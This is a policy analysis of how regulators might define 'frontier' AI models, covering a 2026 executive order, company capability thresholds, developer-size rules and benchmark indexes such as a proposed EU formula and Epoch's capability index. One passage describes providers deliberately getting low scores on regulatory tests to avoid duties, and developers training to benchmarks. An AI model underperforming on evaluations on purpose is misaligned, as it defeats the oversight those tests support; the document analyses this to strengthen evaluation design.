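On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

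Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Another section has a defensive aim and calls on officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

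Despite the word "frontier", the order contains no comparison with other models. A model that transformed video generation wouldn't be covered if it was no better at hacking, but a model with mediocre general abilities could be. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model", and warns of gaps in coverage if the criteria are too narrow, if major developers decline to take part, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

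The government completed the framework on 1 August. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House showed it to selected technology companies, and Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for its publication. It was still not public in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the government released 132 pages in response to a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The White House had still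 not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers.

As a result, a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered, as *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out. A provider near the EU's "most advanced models" standard can at least look up its rivals' published scores.

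If the test questions were public, attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but she objects to also keeping secret the categories of capability, the standard of evidence and the decision process. She wants a developer to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review. Her precedent is export control, under which the government published the encryption key lengths that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods classified. Hacking ability is harder to reduce to one number, but the government could describe the level that triggers review in words, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the test tasks secret.

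Because so little is public, even informed critics describe the category differently. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered models in nearly the words of the Seoul commitments, as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced, and calls "frontier" a "moving relative benchmark". Many people use the word that way, but the order mentions only cyber capabilities. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA in practice sets its threshold by looking at the best current models, or whether it will raise the threshold as they improve.

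Critics also doubt that the scheme is voluntary. The Center for American Progress points out that in June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Just Security argued in June that courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits without a basis in statute. Both points can be true, since a company may decide it is better off complying than going to court.

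Where the line is drawn may also matter less than it appears. The NSA's deputy director wants the agency to have access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The agency has to test a model to find out whether it is covered, so a compute or size rule would still help it decide which models to test first.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

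AI companies have their own dangerous-capability thresholds, as called for in the 2024 Seoul commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier and "Critical" for models that could open up new ones. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Because the baseline year is fixed, the threshold doesn't rise as other models improve. SB 1047's reference to 2024 would have had a similar effect.

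Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly uses "critical capability levels", and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has linked particular capabilities to required safeguards. These documents are more specific than most laws about what a model would have to do, and a company can revise them quickly when the evidence changes. But each applies only to the company that wrote it, and that company usually runs the tests, interprets the results and decides when to rewrite the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 version also let it relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, so a standard meant to be absolute can still depend on what competitors do.

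Early experience showed that these thresholds are hard to apply. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them, although it had not established that it had. OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT Agent two months later. Such caution is sensible when the harm could be very large, but it meant that the company's uncertainty triggered the protections. A company that ran fewer tests, or was easier to reassure, might have decided differently about the same model.

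### Developer size

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to the large developers at the front of the field. A company's annual spending on AI research and development, for example, could trigger the rules. Much of what makes a developer safe or dangerous applies to the whole company, including how well it protects its models and research secrets from theft and how it uses unreleased models internally. A rule that starts with the individual model may miss these factors, and has to be applied again with each release.

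There is also a strong practical case for using developer size. A company's accounts exist before its next model does, auditors already check them, and they don't go out of date when researchers find a more efficient way to train. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that, for frontier AI in general, the law can keep track of developers without a large increase in the government's capacity because few firms build such systems.

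California's SB 53 combines developer size with training compute. It puts some duties on every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and adds more for a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must, for instance, write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act would also tie its requirements to developer size, as Ripon Advance notes in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. According to Restrepo, large developers would publish frameworks, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to verify their safety practices.

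Developer size, especially when measured by revenue, is a poor guide to what a model can do. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet on sale could train the most capable model in the world and still not count as a large developer in California, because its revenue is zero. A test based on research spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would catch it. Neither test would catch a small team that reached the same level cheaply, by distilling a rival's model or finding a much better training method. The case for the size rule therefore depends on frontier models remaining expensive. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to train models at the largest scale, and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. If that continues, regulators will have more companies to track.

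De Mooy's objection applies to all of these triggers. She argues that the capabilities that matter increasingly come from systems in which several models call on each other, share memory and use tools. The company that assembles such a system may not have trained any of the models in it. She therefore wants duties for whoever builds and deploys the system as well as for whoever trained the models. A size rule could cover these companies, but only if lawmakers stopped defining a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model.

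A rule based on developer size would solve the timing problem in Partnership on AI's scheme, because a company that knew it was covered could start its forecasts and pre-systems card without first predicting how its model would rank. But the rule would treat a large company's cheapest chatbot the same as its record-breaking model, unless something else separated the two. Size works well for duties such as security and incident reporting, which a company can carry out across all its work. It is less useful for deciding which model to release in stages or hold back from open release, and the Partnership needs its top category for those decisions.

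### Whether to keep the word "frontier"

Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) argues that the term "frontier AI" does harm and that people should reject it. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier write in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that land grabs, gold rushes and new frontiers gave Americans a "permission structure for imperialism and exploitation", and that the same could easily happen with AI. If the word makes the spread of AI sound like the settlement of empty land, it is an odd choice for a regulator.

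Just Security calls "frontier models" tech jargon with a "sketchy origin story", but the term's earlier history looks fairly innocent. Making Science Public (2023) traced "frontier AI" to around 2018, when a writer used it for research such as deep learning. A search of Scopus, a database of academic papers, produced only nine results, the earliest a 2019 article by Chinese authors on AI in medicine. Scientists have long talked about the frontiers of research without thinking of land grabs. Still, the term flatters the leading AI companies, and it became common only after they took it up.

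Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, mentions Helfrich's criticism but still uses the term "frontier AI", with the Seoul definition. He notes that the term already appears in research, at the international summits and in documents from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a rather weak reply, since a harmful term can also be popular. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* gives a better reply, which is that policymakers sometimes need a short term for the most advanced models at a given moment. "General-purpose AI" covers far more models, and "artificial general intelligence" usually means something that matches people across most tasks. The post also warns against looking only at the most advanced models.

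Changing the name wouldn't make the category easier to apply. The EU calls its top category "systemic risk" and still has to work out which models are the most advanced. A more serious problem is that "frontier" now has several incompatible legal meanings. In California it refers to an amount of compute, in Executive Order 14409 to a secret level of hacking skill, and in the Seoul commitments to a model's rank. By 2028 dozens of models may be "frontier" under California law while using a hundredth of the compute of the largest. Lawmakers could avoid this by naming each category after what it measures, such as "high-compute models", and keeping "frontier" for definitions based on rank. Partnership on AI could then fairly keep the word, but the other half of its label, "paradigm-shifting", would be harder to justify, because a model can set a record in every modality without changing how anyone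 builds the next one.

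## Whether one scale can measure general capability

A definition based on rank needs a way to compare models' overall capability. A single benchmark is too narrow, because the best model at mathematics is often not the best at programming, so the ranking has to combine scores from several benchmarks. There are two well-developed ways to do this. Three researchers proposed a weighted average of benchmark scores for the EU's AI Act. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a method from school testing for its public index of models.

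### A weighted average for the EU

The AI Act's strictest rules cover models that match the most advanced ones, but the Act doesn't explain how to compare them. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests a method. The three wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

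The worked example uses four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with ten options per question. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can each take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest of five levels in a collection of maths problems, and HumanEval tests programming. The example covers 33 models and uses statistical estimates for a few missing scores.

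The first step is to standardise the scores. Scores vary more on some benchmarks than on others, so a ten-point lead can be less impressive on one than on another. Standardising corrects for this by subtracting the benchmark's average from each model's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation, a measure of spread.

Next comes principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, this sum rises with every benchmark, and the authors interpret it as general capability. The two steps together give a formula that anyone can apply to a new model:

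Score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. A model with average results on all four scores zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because its scores varied least. After standardisation, the four benchmarks have almost equal weight, between 23% and 26% each.

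The regulator then picks a reference model that it considers just capable enough to be covered, and that model's score becomes the threshold. The paper uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. The table applies the formula to GPT-4o, to an invented model and to a model that gets everything right.

| Benchmark | Multiplier | GPT-4o | Invented model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735, adds 1.91 | 0.80, adds 2.08 | 1.00, adds 2.60 |
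| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439, adds 1.44 | 0.65, adds 2.13 | 1.00, adds 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476, adds 1.09 | 0.80, adds 1.84 | 1.00, adds 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902, adds 1.79 | 0.90, adds 1.78 | 1.00, adds 1.98 |
| Total after subtracting 5.25 | | 0.99 (0.98 with these rounded multipliers) | 2.58 | 4.90 |

The invented model is no better than GPT-4o at programming, but it scores well above the threshold because it is far ahead in science and maths. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A model with 0.85, 0.80 and 0.90 on the first three benchmarks and zero on HumanEval would have an overall score of about 1.65, so it would count as one of the most advanced models in the world despite solving none of HumanEval's programming problems.

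Because the weights are nearly equal, the paper also offers a simpler version, which is roughly the plain average of the four scores. GPT-4o's average is 0.64 and the invented model's is 0.79. According to the paper, this version loses very little, and a provider, a judge or a journalist could check it by hand.

### The ceiling on the score

The highest possible score on this scale is 4.90, which a model would get by answering every question correctly. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 3.11, the highest of the 33 models. That is 2.12 points above GPT-4o and 1.79 below the maximum, so no later model, however capable, could beat o3-mini by as much as o3-mini beat GPT-4o.

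This is a small problem for a rule like the EU's, since a model with perfect scores clearly matches the leaders. It is a much bigger problem for a category like Partnership on AI's, which depends on how far a model surpasses the leaders. Two models could both score 4.90 even if one was slightly better than any earlier model and the other was far better.

Benchmarks usually reach this state, called saturation, in one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore drop a benchmark from the basket once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. This rule would remove benchmarks very late. In their own data, the two best scores on HumanEval were 97.0% and 95.1%, so it did not count as saturated, although they thought it might no longer meaningfully separate leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierMath Tier 4,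 a set of extremely hard maths problems, as saturated because the model scores 98%. The one-point rule would keep that benchmark even if the three most capable models all scored 98%. The regulator could reduce this problem by setting a lower ceiling for benchmarks with wrong answers in their answer keys.

The paper recommends reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. New tests would keep the scale useful for the most capable models, but they would change what a score means. If the regulator replaced HumanEval in July, a score of 2.58 in August would not be comparable with the same score in June. The regulator could find the equivalent threshold by running the reference model on the new set of benchmarks, but to compare the size of two advances, it would have to rerun all the models involved.

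New tests may also gain acceptance too late. The paper suggests more than 100 citations as one sign that a benchmark is generally accepted. A new benchmark might take a year to collect those, which is a large part of its useful life. The paper treats the citation count only as a rough indicator, and suggests that an expert group could commission new tests where needed.

The update rule also leaves much to judgement. The threshold should fall between the weakest model in the "most advanced" group and the strongest model outside it, so somebody has to decide first which models belong in the group. The paper calls this a legal and political choice. By July 2025, it already considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. The formula is useful for applying a threshold consistently once someone has chosen it, but it doesn't determine how many models the threshold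 should cover.

### Running the tests honestly

Testing every model on every benchmark would be wasteful, so the proposal works in stages:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% is out.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. A model below 40% and 45% respectively is out.
3. The remaining models take the other tests, and the provider calculates the overall score.

The percentages are illustrative. Applied to the 33 models, the first stage would remove 19. The second would remove one more if a model must fail both tests, or three more if failing either is enough; the wording is unclear. Nine models, including GPT-4o itself, reach the final threshold, and the earlier stages would remove none of them. The stages could still remove a model that the formula would include. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro and perfect scores elsewhere would total 3.96, well above every model in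 the sample, but would fail the first stage. Such an uneven model is unlikely, but a new design might produce one, and regulators would want to know about it.

The last stage would also include parts of two tests in which a model works as an agent, SWE-Bench-verified for fixing software and MLE-Bench for machine learning engineering. The worked example omits both. To keep costs down, the paper suggests using 50 of the 500 SWE-Bench tasks and avoiding benchmarks that cost more than about $1,000 to run or take one skilled person more than three days.

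Providers usually want high scores, but under this proposal a low score would mean fewer duties, so a company could train its model to do badly on the tests or run them carelessly. The proposal's main defence is a detailed testing procedure. On the question-and-answer tests, for example, the model reasons step by step, sees no worked examples, and takes most tests three times. Providers may not train on the test questions, and the regulator can keep some questions secret to catch those that do. If the regulator gets substantially better results than the provider with the same methods, the regulator's results count.

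The paper also argues that reputation would discourage cheating, because customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor model. This is less convincing, because a provider could give the regulator a modest score from the standard procedure and advertise a much better one from its own, and customers would see only the second. The paper notes that the best published scores on MMLU-Pro already come mostly from elaborate setups, such as showing the model 32 examples and taking the best of eight answers.

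An honest mistake can distort a model's score as much as cheating can. In the paper's data, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Epoch AI, using other test results, estimated R1's capability at about ten points above GPT-4o's on an index where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. The paper's table also gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 73.3% on the hardest maths problems, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. That figure is hard to believe and may be one of the entries filled in statistically. The paper describes its work as a proof of concept with many known failures. A regulator could easily have caught both errors, but only by looking at individual results, because the formula produces a plausible-looking number even when the data are wrong.

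### How stable the ranking is

The annexes test how well the ranking holds up under small changes. They use Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Leaving out any one of the four benchmarks gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, so only 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs of models swapped places. Using only two benchmarks gave values between 0.80 and 0.88. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points to every score gave 0.91. Removing 30 of the 33 models at random from the calculation still gave an average of 0.81.

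These are good results, but the test was fairly easy because the models ranged from Llama 2 to o3-mini, and almost any sensible exam would rank those two correctly. A regulator would care most about models close to the threshold, where the method is much less stable. Mistral Large scored 0.94 against GPT-4o's 0.99, and about half a percentage point more on each benchmark would have brought it level.

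### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Replacing benchmarks would be less disruptive if the old and new ones shared a scale. School examiners solved a similar problem with item response theory, which compares students who took different exams by estimating how hard each exam was. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to AI models, and Epoch AI uses the adapted version for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

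Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, in which C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. As capability rises further, the score approaches 100% without reaching it, and the slope determines how quickly. Two of the benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore very good at separating models near its level but of little use for separating models far above or below it.

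Two models that never took the same test can be compared through another model that took both tests. In an invented example, an old test has a difficulty of 120, and both the old and new tests have a slope of 0.1. An early model scores 50% on the old test, so its capability is 120. A second model scores 88% on the old test, which puts its capability at 140, and only 12% on the new test, so the new test must have a difficulty of 160. A third model takes only the new test and scores 50%, so its capability is 160, which is 40 points above the first model's.

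Nobody knows these values in advance, so a computer estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, looking for the values that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Working with so many missing scores is a major advantage over the EU proposal, which needs a score for every model on every benchmark and has to fill any gaps. Ho and colleagues' calculation includes no release dates or training compute, yet newer models generally came out ahead of older ones, which suggests that it measures something real.

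Scores from two sets of benchmarks are comparable only if enough results link the sets. Anthropic has an internal version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect these private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page. A developer would have to run enough of the public tests to place an unreleased model on the public scale.

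### What the index shows now

Epoch AI's index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to its *Overview*. The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, just as water freezes at 0 in Celsius and 32 in Fahrenheit. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values fix the scale for every other score.

| Model | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
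| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last two scores come from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and the others come from an earlier Epoch dataset. Epoch changed its statistical method between the two, mainly to estimate uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so the two sets are roughly comparable.

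Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting the scale by comparing pairs of familiar models. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which was 24 points above GPT-4, so by this measure the field has advanced as far since GPT-5 as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The weighted average could not have shown this, because GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on every test in a set hard enough for Fable 5.2.

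Whether the two advances really are equal depends on the formula. Epoch says that in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the score. When the index launched, a gain of about five points went with a doubling of the length of task that AI could complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. At that rate, each five-point gain would add twice as many hours as the one before. A regulator that defined a significant advance as a number of ECI points would be choosing to treat those gains as equal.

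Scores can also change after release. Epoch estimates all of them together, so a new result for one model can slightly change the score of another whose own results haven't changed. Epoch's first breakdown of GPT-6 Astra put it at 166, three points below its score in November. Researchers can tolerate such changes, but a company whose legal duties depended on the score would want to know which estimate counts. A regulator could freeze the score on a fixed date.

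### A scale without a top

The ECI has no maximum score in principle, because adding a harder benchmark extends the scale upwards, but someone has to build that benchmark before models score near the maximum on the existing ones. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, and gave FrontierMath Tier 4 as an example of a very difficult benchmark. Within about a year, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4.

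Perfect scores are especially difficult to handle because the curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score on its own would imply infinite capability. Epoch therefore counts 100% as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would imply only 22 points. A model's other scores limit the effect of this choice on its final result but do not remove it. A November 2026 post by Tim H, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out this sensitivity soon after Epoch introduced the new method.

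Very hard tests have the opposite problem. When nearly every model scores close to zero, researchers can tell that a test is difficult but not how difficult. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. A new benchmark is therefore most informative once some models start to do fairly well on it.

Epoch also includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for factors such as guessing. This rule is sensible for most models, but it could exclude the kind of model that a frontier category is meant to identify. A new model that scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks would have no ECI score until Epoch could test it on something harder. The index therefore measures large advances much better than the weighted average does, but only while enough difficult tests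 are available.

### The evidence for a single general ability

Both methods assume that one number can capture most of the differences between models. Results on different benchmarks are closely related; if they weren't, the number would be meaningless. In the EU proposal's data, the first component, on which the formula is based, accounts for 69% of the variation between models, compared with about 25% if the four benchmarks were unrelated. Faulty results such as DeepSeek-R1's may have made the relationship look weaker than it is.

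Hobbhahn and colleagues drew their method from a 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that three components explained 97% of the variation in benchmark results. They also cite Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Ilić and Gignac (2024) as evidence that studies of this kind consistently find between one and three main factors. But if there are three factors rather than one, a single score hides differences that a regulator might care about.

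Ho and colleagues ran a more demanding test by checking whether the single number could predict actual results. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. It also tracked the length of task that models can complete, a measure from separate research, with a fit (R²) of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. A few individual benchmarks fit better than the combined number, but each had only a few models in common with that research, so a close fit could more easily occur by chance.

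This is strong evidence that the scale can order models released over several years, but weaker evidence that it can order the leading models of a single month, which a frontier definition needs to do. In a primary school, height and vocabulary both increase with age, so one "growth" score would explain much of the difference between pupils. Within a single class, though, the tallest child needn't know the most words. AI models may well be similar. Later models have had more compute, better data and better training than earlier ones, which improves nearly everything at once. Among models of the same age, other differences matter more. Ilić and Gignac raise a related doubt in the title of their paper, where they ask whether the pattern indicates general intelligence or only "achievement".

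### Models with uneven strengths

The differences between developers fit this account. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a software test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The paper also describes an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, who applied PCA to nearly the same data. His first component was close to general capability. He called the second "Claudiness", a mix of strong coding with poor vision and maths. Together, the two components explained most of the variation.

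Later models are uneven too, even within text. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and set a record of 170 in maths. In software engineering, one of the most commercially important uses of AI, it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A definition that used only the overall score would treat Astra as a new leader, while one that required an advance in every major subject would not.

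The choice of benchmarks also affects the ranking. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 59 on the company's own index and GPT-6 Astra about 57. Epoch's index ranks Astra higher, with a 72% probability that it is the more capable of the two. Neither result is clearly wrong, since the two models are close, 72% is far from certain, and the indexes use different tests. Both indexes put Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of the others. A clear leader is likely to come first on any reasonable index, but the order of the models just behind it can depend on which index is used.

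Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on their results, even though the questions would be the same. The EU proposal has a similar weakness, since a basket with four coding tests and one science test would mostly measure coding. An expert group that chose the benchmarks would therefore have considerable influence over which company ranked first, and should probably explain its choices publicly.

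One remedy is to use several scales. Epoch already publishes separate scores for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, and Ho and colleagues suggest developing versions of their model with more than one dimension. Several scales would describe models more accurately, but a regulator would then need a rule for a model that led on one scale and trailed on another. For a first screening, a single score with the subject scores beside it seems a reasonable compromise. Regulators could then look more closely at any model that set a clear record in a subject, even if its overall score was ordinary. This would also help identify highly specialised models, which Epoch warns may score low on the general index despite being very capable in their field.

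### What the underlying tests measure

An index is only as good as its benchmarks, and researchers did not design most of them to measure general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces modern benchmarks to efforts to compare how well methods worked in practical applications, and adds that a test becomes a benchmark once a research community has "picked up" its use. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review whose authors include editors of the EU proposal, also treats benchmarks as tests that researchers have chosen to share. A community may adopt a test because it is cheap and convenient, so adoption is weak evidence that the test covers the abilities that matter.

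Many benchmarks also have defects. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, of eight benchmarks Epoch had recently reviewed, it verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four. Eight benchmarks are not a representative sample of the field, but the result is a reason not to adopt a test just because it is popular. Wrong answers in the answer key lower the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly, and can reward a model that has learned the same mistakes.

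Developers can also train models for particular tests, which raises the models' scores more than their real ability. Epoch sees some evidence that companies releasing open-weight models do this more aggressively, so those models may be further behind than they look. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch reduces this selection by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, whose operators publish low scores as well as high ones.

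Combining many tests helps with some of these faults. If one benchmark has a bad answer key, 40 others dilute the error, but they don't correct a bias that all the benchmarks share. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards maths and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general lack realism and miss much economically useful work. Adding more tests of the same kind would make the index more precise without fixing these problems.

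Tests on real work are a useful check on benchmark scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, so a record score isn't proof that a model can do a job. The index may still rank the models correctly, because the best available model can fall short of a person. The ranking matters more for a definition based on advances over other models, and no comparable set of real tasks yet covers enough models to replace the benchmarks.

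### Scales built mostly on text

These scales are based mostly on text. All four benchmarks in the EU proposal's formula consist of written questions or programming problems, and the two agent tests it would add are about software. A small minority of the tests in the Epoch index involve images, such as GeoBench and a test of visual physics, but they measure how well a model understands a picture, not how well it can make one.

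Epoch's method makes it hard to extend the ECI to images and video. It needs scores between 0% and 100%, so it leaves out rankings built from head-to-head votes, such as WebDev Arena, in which people choose the better of two websites. People often judge generated images and video the same way, because pictures have no answer key. A video generator could be far better than every rival and still have no ECI score, since it cannot answer maths questions and nobody has given it four suitable tests. "General capability" on either scale therefore means general ability at written questions, maths and code, and a record score is not evidence of an advance in sound, video or robot movement.

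## How large an advance must be to count as significant

Under Partnership on AI's definition, a new model that comes out ahead on a regulator's chosen scale counts as frontier only if its lead is significant. To judge whether it is, the regulator needs a unit for measuring the lead and a minimum margin. The regulator also has to rule out luck, because a model's score depends partly on which questions are on the test.

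### Leads that could be luck

GPQA-diamond, one of the science tests in the EU proposal, has 198 questions, a small sample of all the questions someone could have written at that level. A model's standard error is the typical gap between its score on this sample and its score on the full range of such questions. For a model that gets a fraction p of n questions right, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

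A model scoring 85% on a 198-question benchmark has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the model's true level could easily be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

Suppose the old record-holder got 168 questions right (85%) and a new model gets 174 (88%). If the regulator compares only the totals, the sampling error in both scores counts, and the standard error of the gap is about 3.4 points. The 95% interval for the new model's lead runs from −3.7 to +9.8 points, so the new model may be worse.

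*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the models question by question. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so this removes much of the chance variation from the comparison. Suppose the two models' results differed on only 14 questions, and the new one got 10 of those right. The standard error falls to 1.9 points and the interval runs from −0.7 to +6.7, so the lead is still uncertain. But if the new model got every question right that the old one did, plus six more, the interval would be +0.6 to +5.4 and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The totals are 168 and 174 in both cases, so a regulator needs each model's result on every question as well as its total score.

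Asking each question several times also helps, since a model may not give the same answer twice. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, calculates that for a 198-question test to detect a gap between two models four times out of five, the gap must be at least 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. Detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,000 questions, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question. These figures are too high because an arithmetic error in the paper overstates how much the gap varies from question to question. On the paper's own assumptions, they should be about 12.9 points, 6.8 points and 730 questions.

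Some tests also contain less information than their length suggests. MGSM's 2,500 maths questions are 250 questions translated into several languages, and DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for these groups of related questions, using real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error nearly doubled on MGSM and tripled on DROP.

A longer test has less sampling error, so it can detect trivial leads. With 20,000 questions, a lead of half a point could be statistically significant, which means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. A lead that small wouldn't justify applying the strictest safety practices to a model. Statistical significance is a sensible minimum, but the definition also needs to specify how large the lead must be.

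### Four units for an advance

On a hypothetical index, the best score rises by 15 points a year. A new model scores 10 points more than the trend predicts for its release date. The field would have needed another 10/15 of a year to reach that score, so the model is eight months early.

The table gives this one advance in four units. The conversions assume that the benchmark has a slope of 0.1 on Epoch AI's curve and that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training methods, grows ninefold a year.

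| Unit | Size of the advance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark points | 23 if the trend predicts a score of 50%, but 6 if it predicts 90% |
| Index points | 10 |
| Effective compute | 4.3 times |
| Time | 8 months |

With a margin of ten benchmark points, this model would qualify on one test but not on the other, although the advance is the same. If the best score is already above 90%, no model could qualify. Index points avoid this problem as long as the index's formula holds, but "ten points" means little to anyone who doesn't know the index, and a different index would need a different margin.

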